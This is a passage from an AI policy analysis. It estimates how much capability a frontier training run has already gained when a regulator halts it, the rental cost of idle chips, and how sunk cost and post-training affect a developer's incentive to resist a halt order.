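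The finished model's predicted loss is 1.7798. A smaller model trained by the same recipe with as much computation as GPT-4 would have a predicted loss of 1.8344, so the improvement is 0.0546. At 37% of the run, the predicted loss is 1.8001, which is already 63% of that improvement. Epoch AI researchers later found errors in DeepMind's fit and re-estimated the law from the same experiments. The table gives the results for both versions.

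| Day | Computation used | Share of the improvement, original law | Share of the improvement, Epoch AI's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 45% | 60% |
| 44 | 37% | 63% | 73% |
| 60 | 50% | 75% | 82% |
| 104 | 87% | 95% | 97% |

The share depends heavily on the starting point for the comparison. Measured from an untrained model, the share at 37% would be above 99%, because a model learns basic vocabulary and grammar very early. The comparison with GPT-4's computation is more useful to a regulator worried about new abilities.

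These figures are only a rough guide. DeepMind's largest experiments used models with about 16 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size assumed here, and developers have changed their methods since. The scaling law also predicts only loss, so a regulator can't use it to predict when a dangerous ability will appear.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run would probably be somewhat worse than the scaling law predicts. DeepMind adjusted its training schedule to the planned length of each experiment, so the scaling law describes runs that were meant to end when they did. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has not yet had the smaller parameter updates that come at the end. If a regulator gives the developer a week to stop, the developer could use the week to make those updates and end up with a better model. An order to stop should therefore specify whether the developer may make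 them first.

Post-training makes the halted model even more valuable. If the order covers only pre-training, the developer could begin RL on the day-44 checkpoint the next day. A regulator that wants to limit the model's abilities has to stop post-training as well as pre-training.

Stopping pre-training at 87% does little to limit the model's abilities, because on these estimates the last 16 days add only 3 to 5% of the improvement. The regulator can still usefully prevent RL, internal use or release. It might also need to stop the run to prevent immediate harm, such as an attack by an agent, however much training is left.

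### Idle chips and late halts

The earlier estimate of the cost of idle chips, about $2.6 million a day, counted only their purchase price. Rent also covers the building, electricity, staff, finance and the owner's profit. The 120,000 chips in the example provide 2.88 million chip-hours a day. At $2.50 an hour, near the middle of the range customers commonly paid for H100s in 2025, renting them costs $7.2 million a day. Each 50-cent change in the hourly price changes the daily cost by $1.44 million. At $2.50 an hour, an 11-day halt would cost $79 million and a 30-day halt $216 million.

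This is a realistic number of chips for a frontier run. OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Those chips were probably newer and more expensive than H100s, so leaving them idle would have cost more. But a developer with other work for its chips loses much less than the full rent, and OpenAI continued some smaller training runs during its pauses.

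Meeting the conditions for resuming can delay training as much as the halt itself. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the model use it monitors. Adding this to the example's 48-day RL phase on the same chips would lengthen training by almost ten days, if generating the model's attempts took up nearly all of that phase. This delay would recur with every run, unlike that of a single pause. OpenAI also wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays", but it gave no total.

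Some people expect late halts to be politically harder because the developer has already spent so much. At $2.50 an hour, the full example run costs $864 million. The developer has spent about $320 million when the run is 37% complete and about $750 million when it is 87% complete. A minister may find it hard to tell a company that it has wasted $750 million, especially if the evidence of danger is uncertain.

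Strictly, the developer's decision should depend on what it would gain by continuing, not on money it cannot recover. With the run 87% complete, it needs 16 more days and $115 million to finish a model that could earn far more than that, so it has good reason to fight an order that stops it from using the model at all. If the order lets it keep and use the checkpoint, the developer gives up much less and has less reason to fight, but such an order also achieves the least.

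The regulator's case for halting a run may get stronger during training. Before training, the regulator has only forecasts to show a court. By day 104 of a run, it may have a checkpoint that can carry out a cyberattack, and that evidence could easily outweigh sympathy for the developer's losses. Governments have stopped expensive projects even after completion. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, much of it paid by electricity customers, and closed without ever operating commercially after officials refused to approve an evacuation plan.

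Sunk cost is a political obstacle to halting a run, but probably a smaller one than the value of a nearly finished model. A government could reduce both obstacles by ordering short holds early in a run, when the developer has less at stake, and by deciding in advance who pays if the concern is mistaken. A 14-day hold on the example run would cost at most about $101 million in rent, which is a lot for a false alarm but less than an eighth of the cost of the run.
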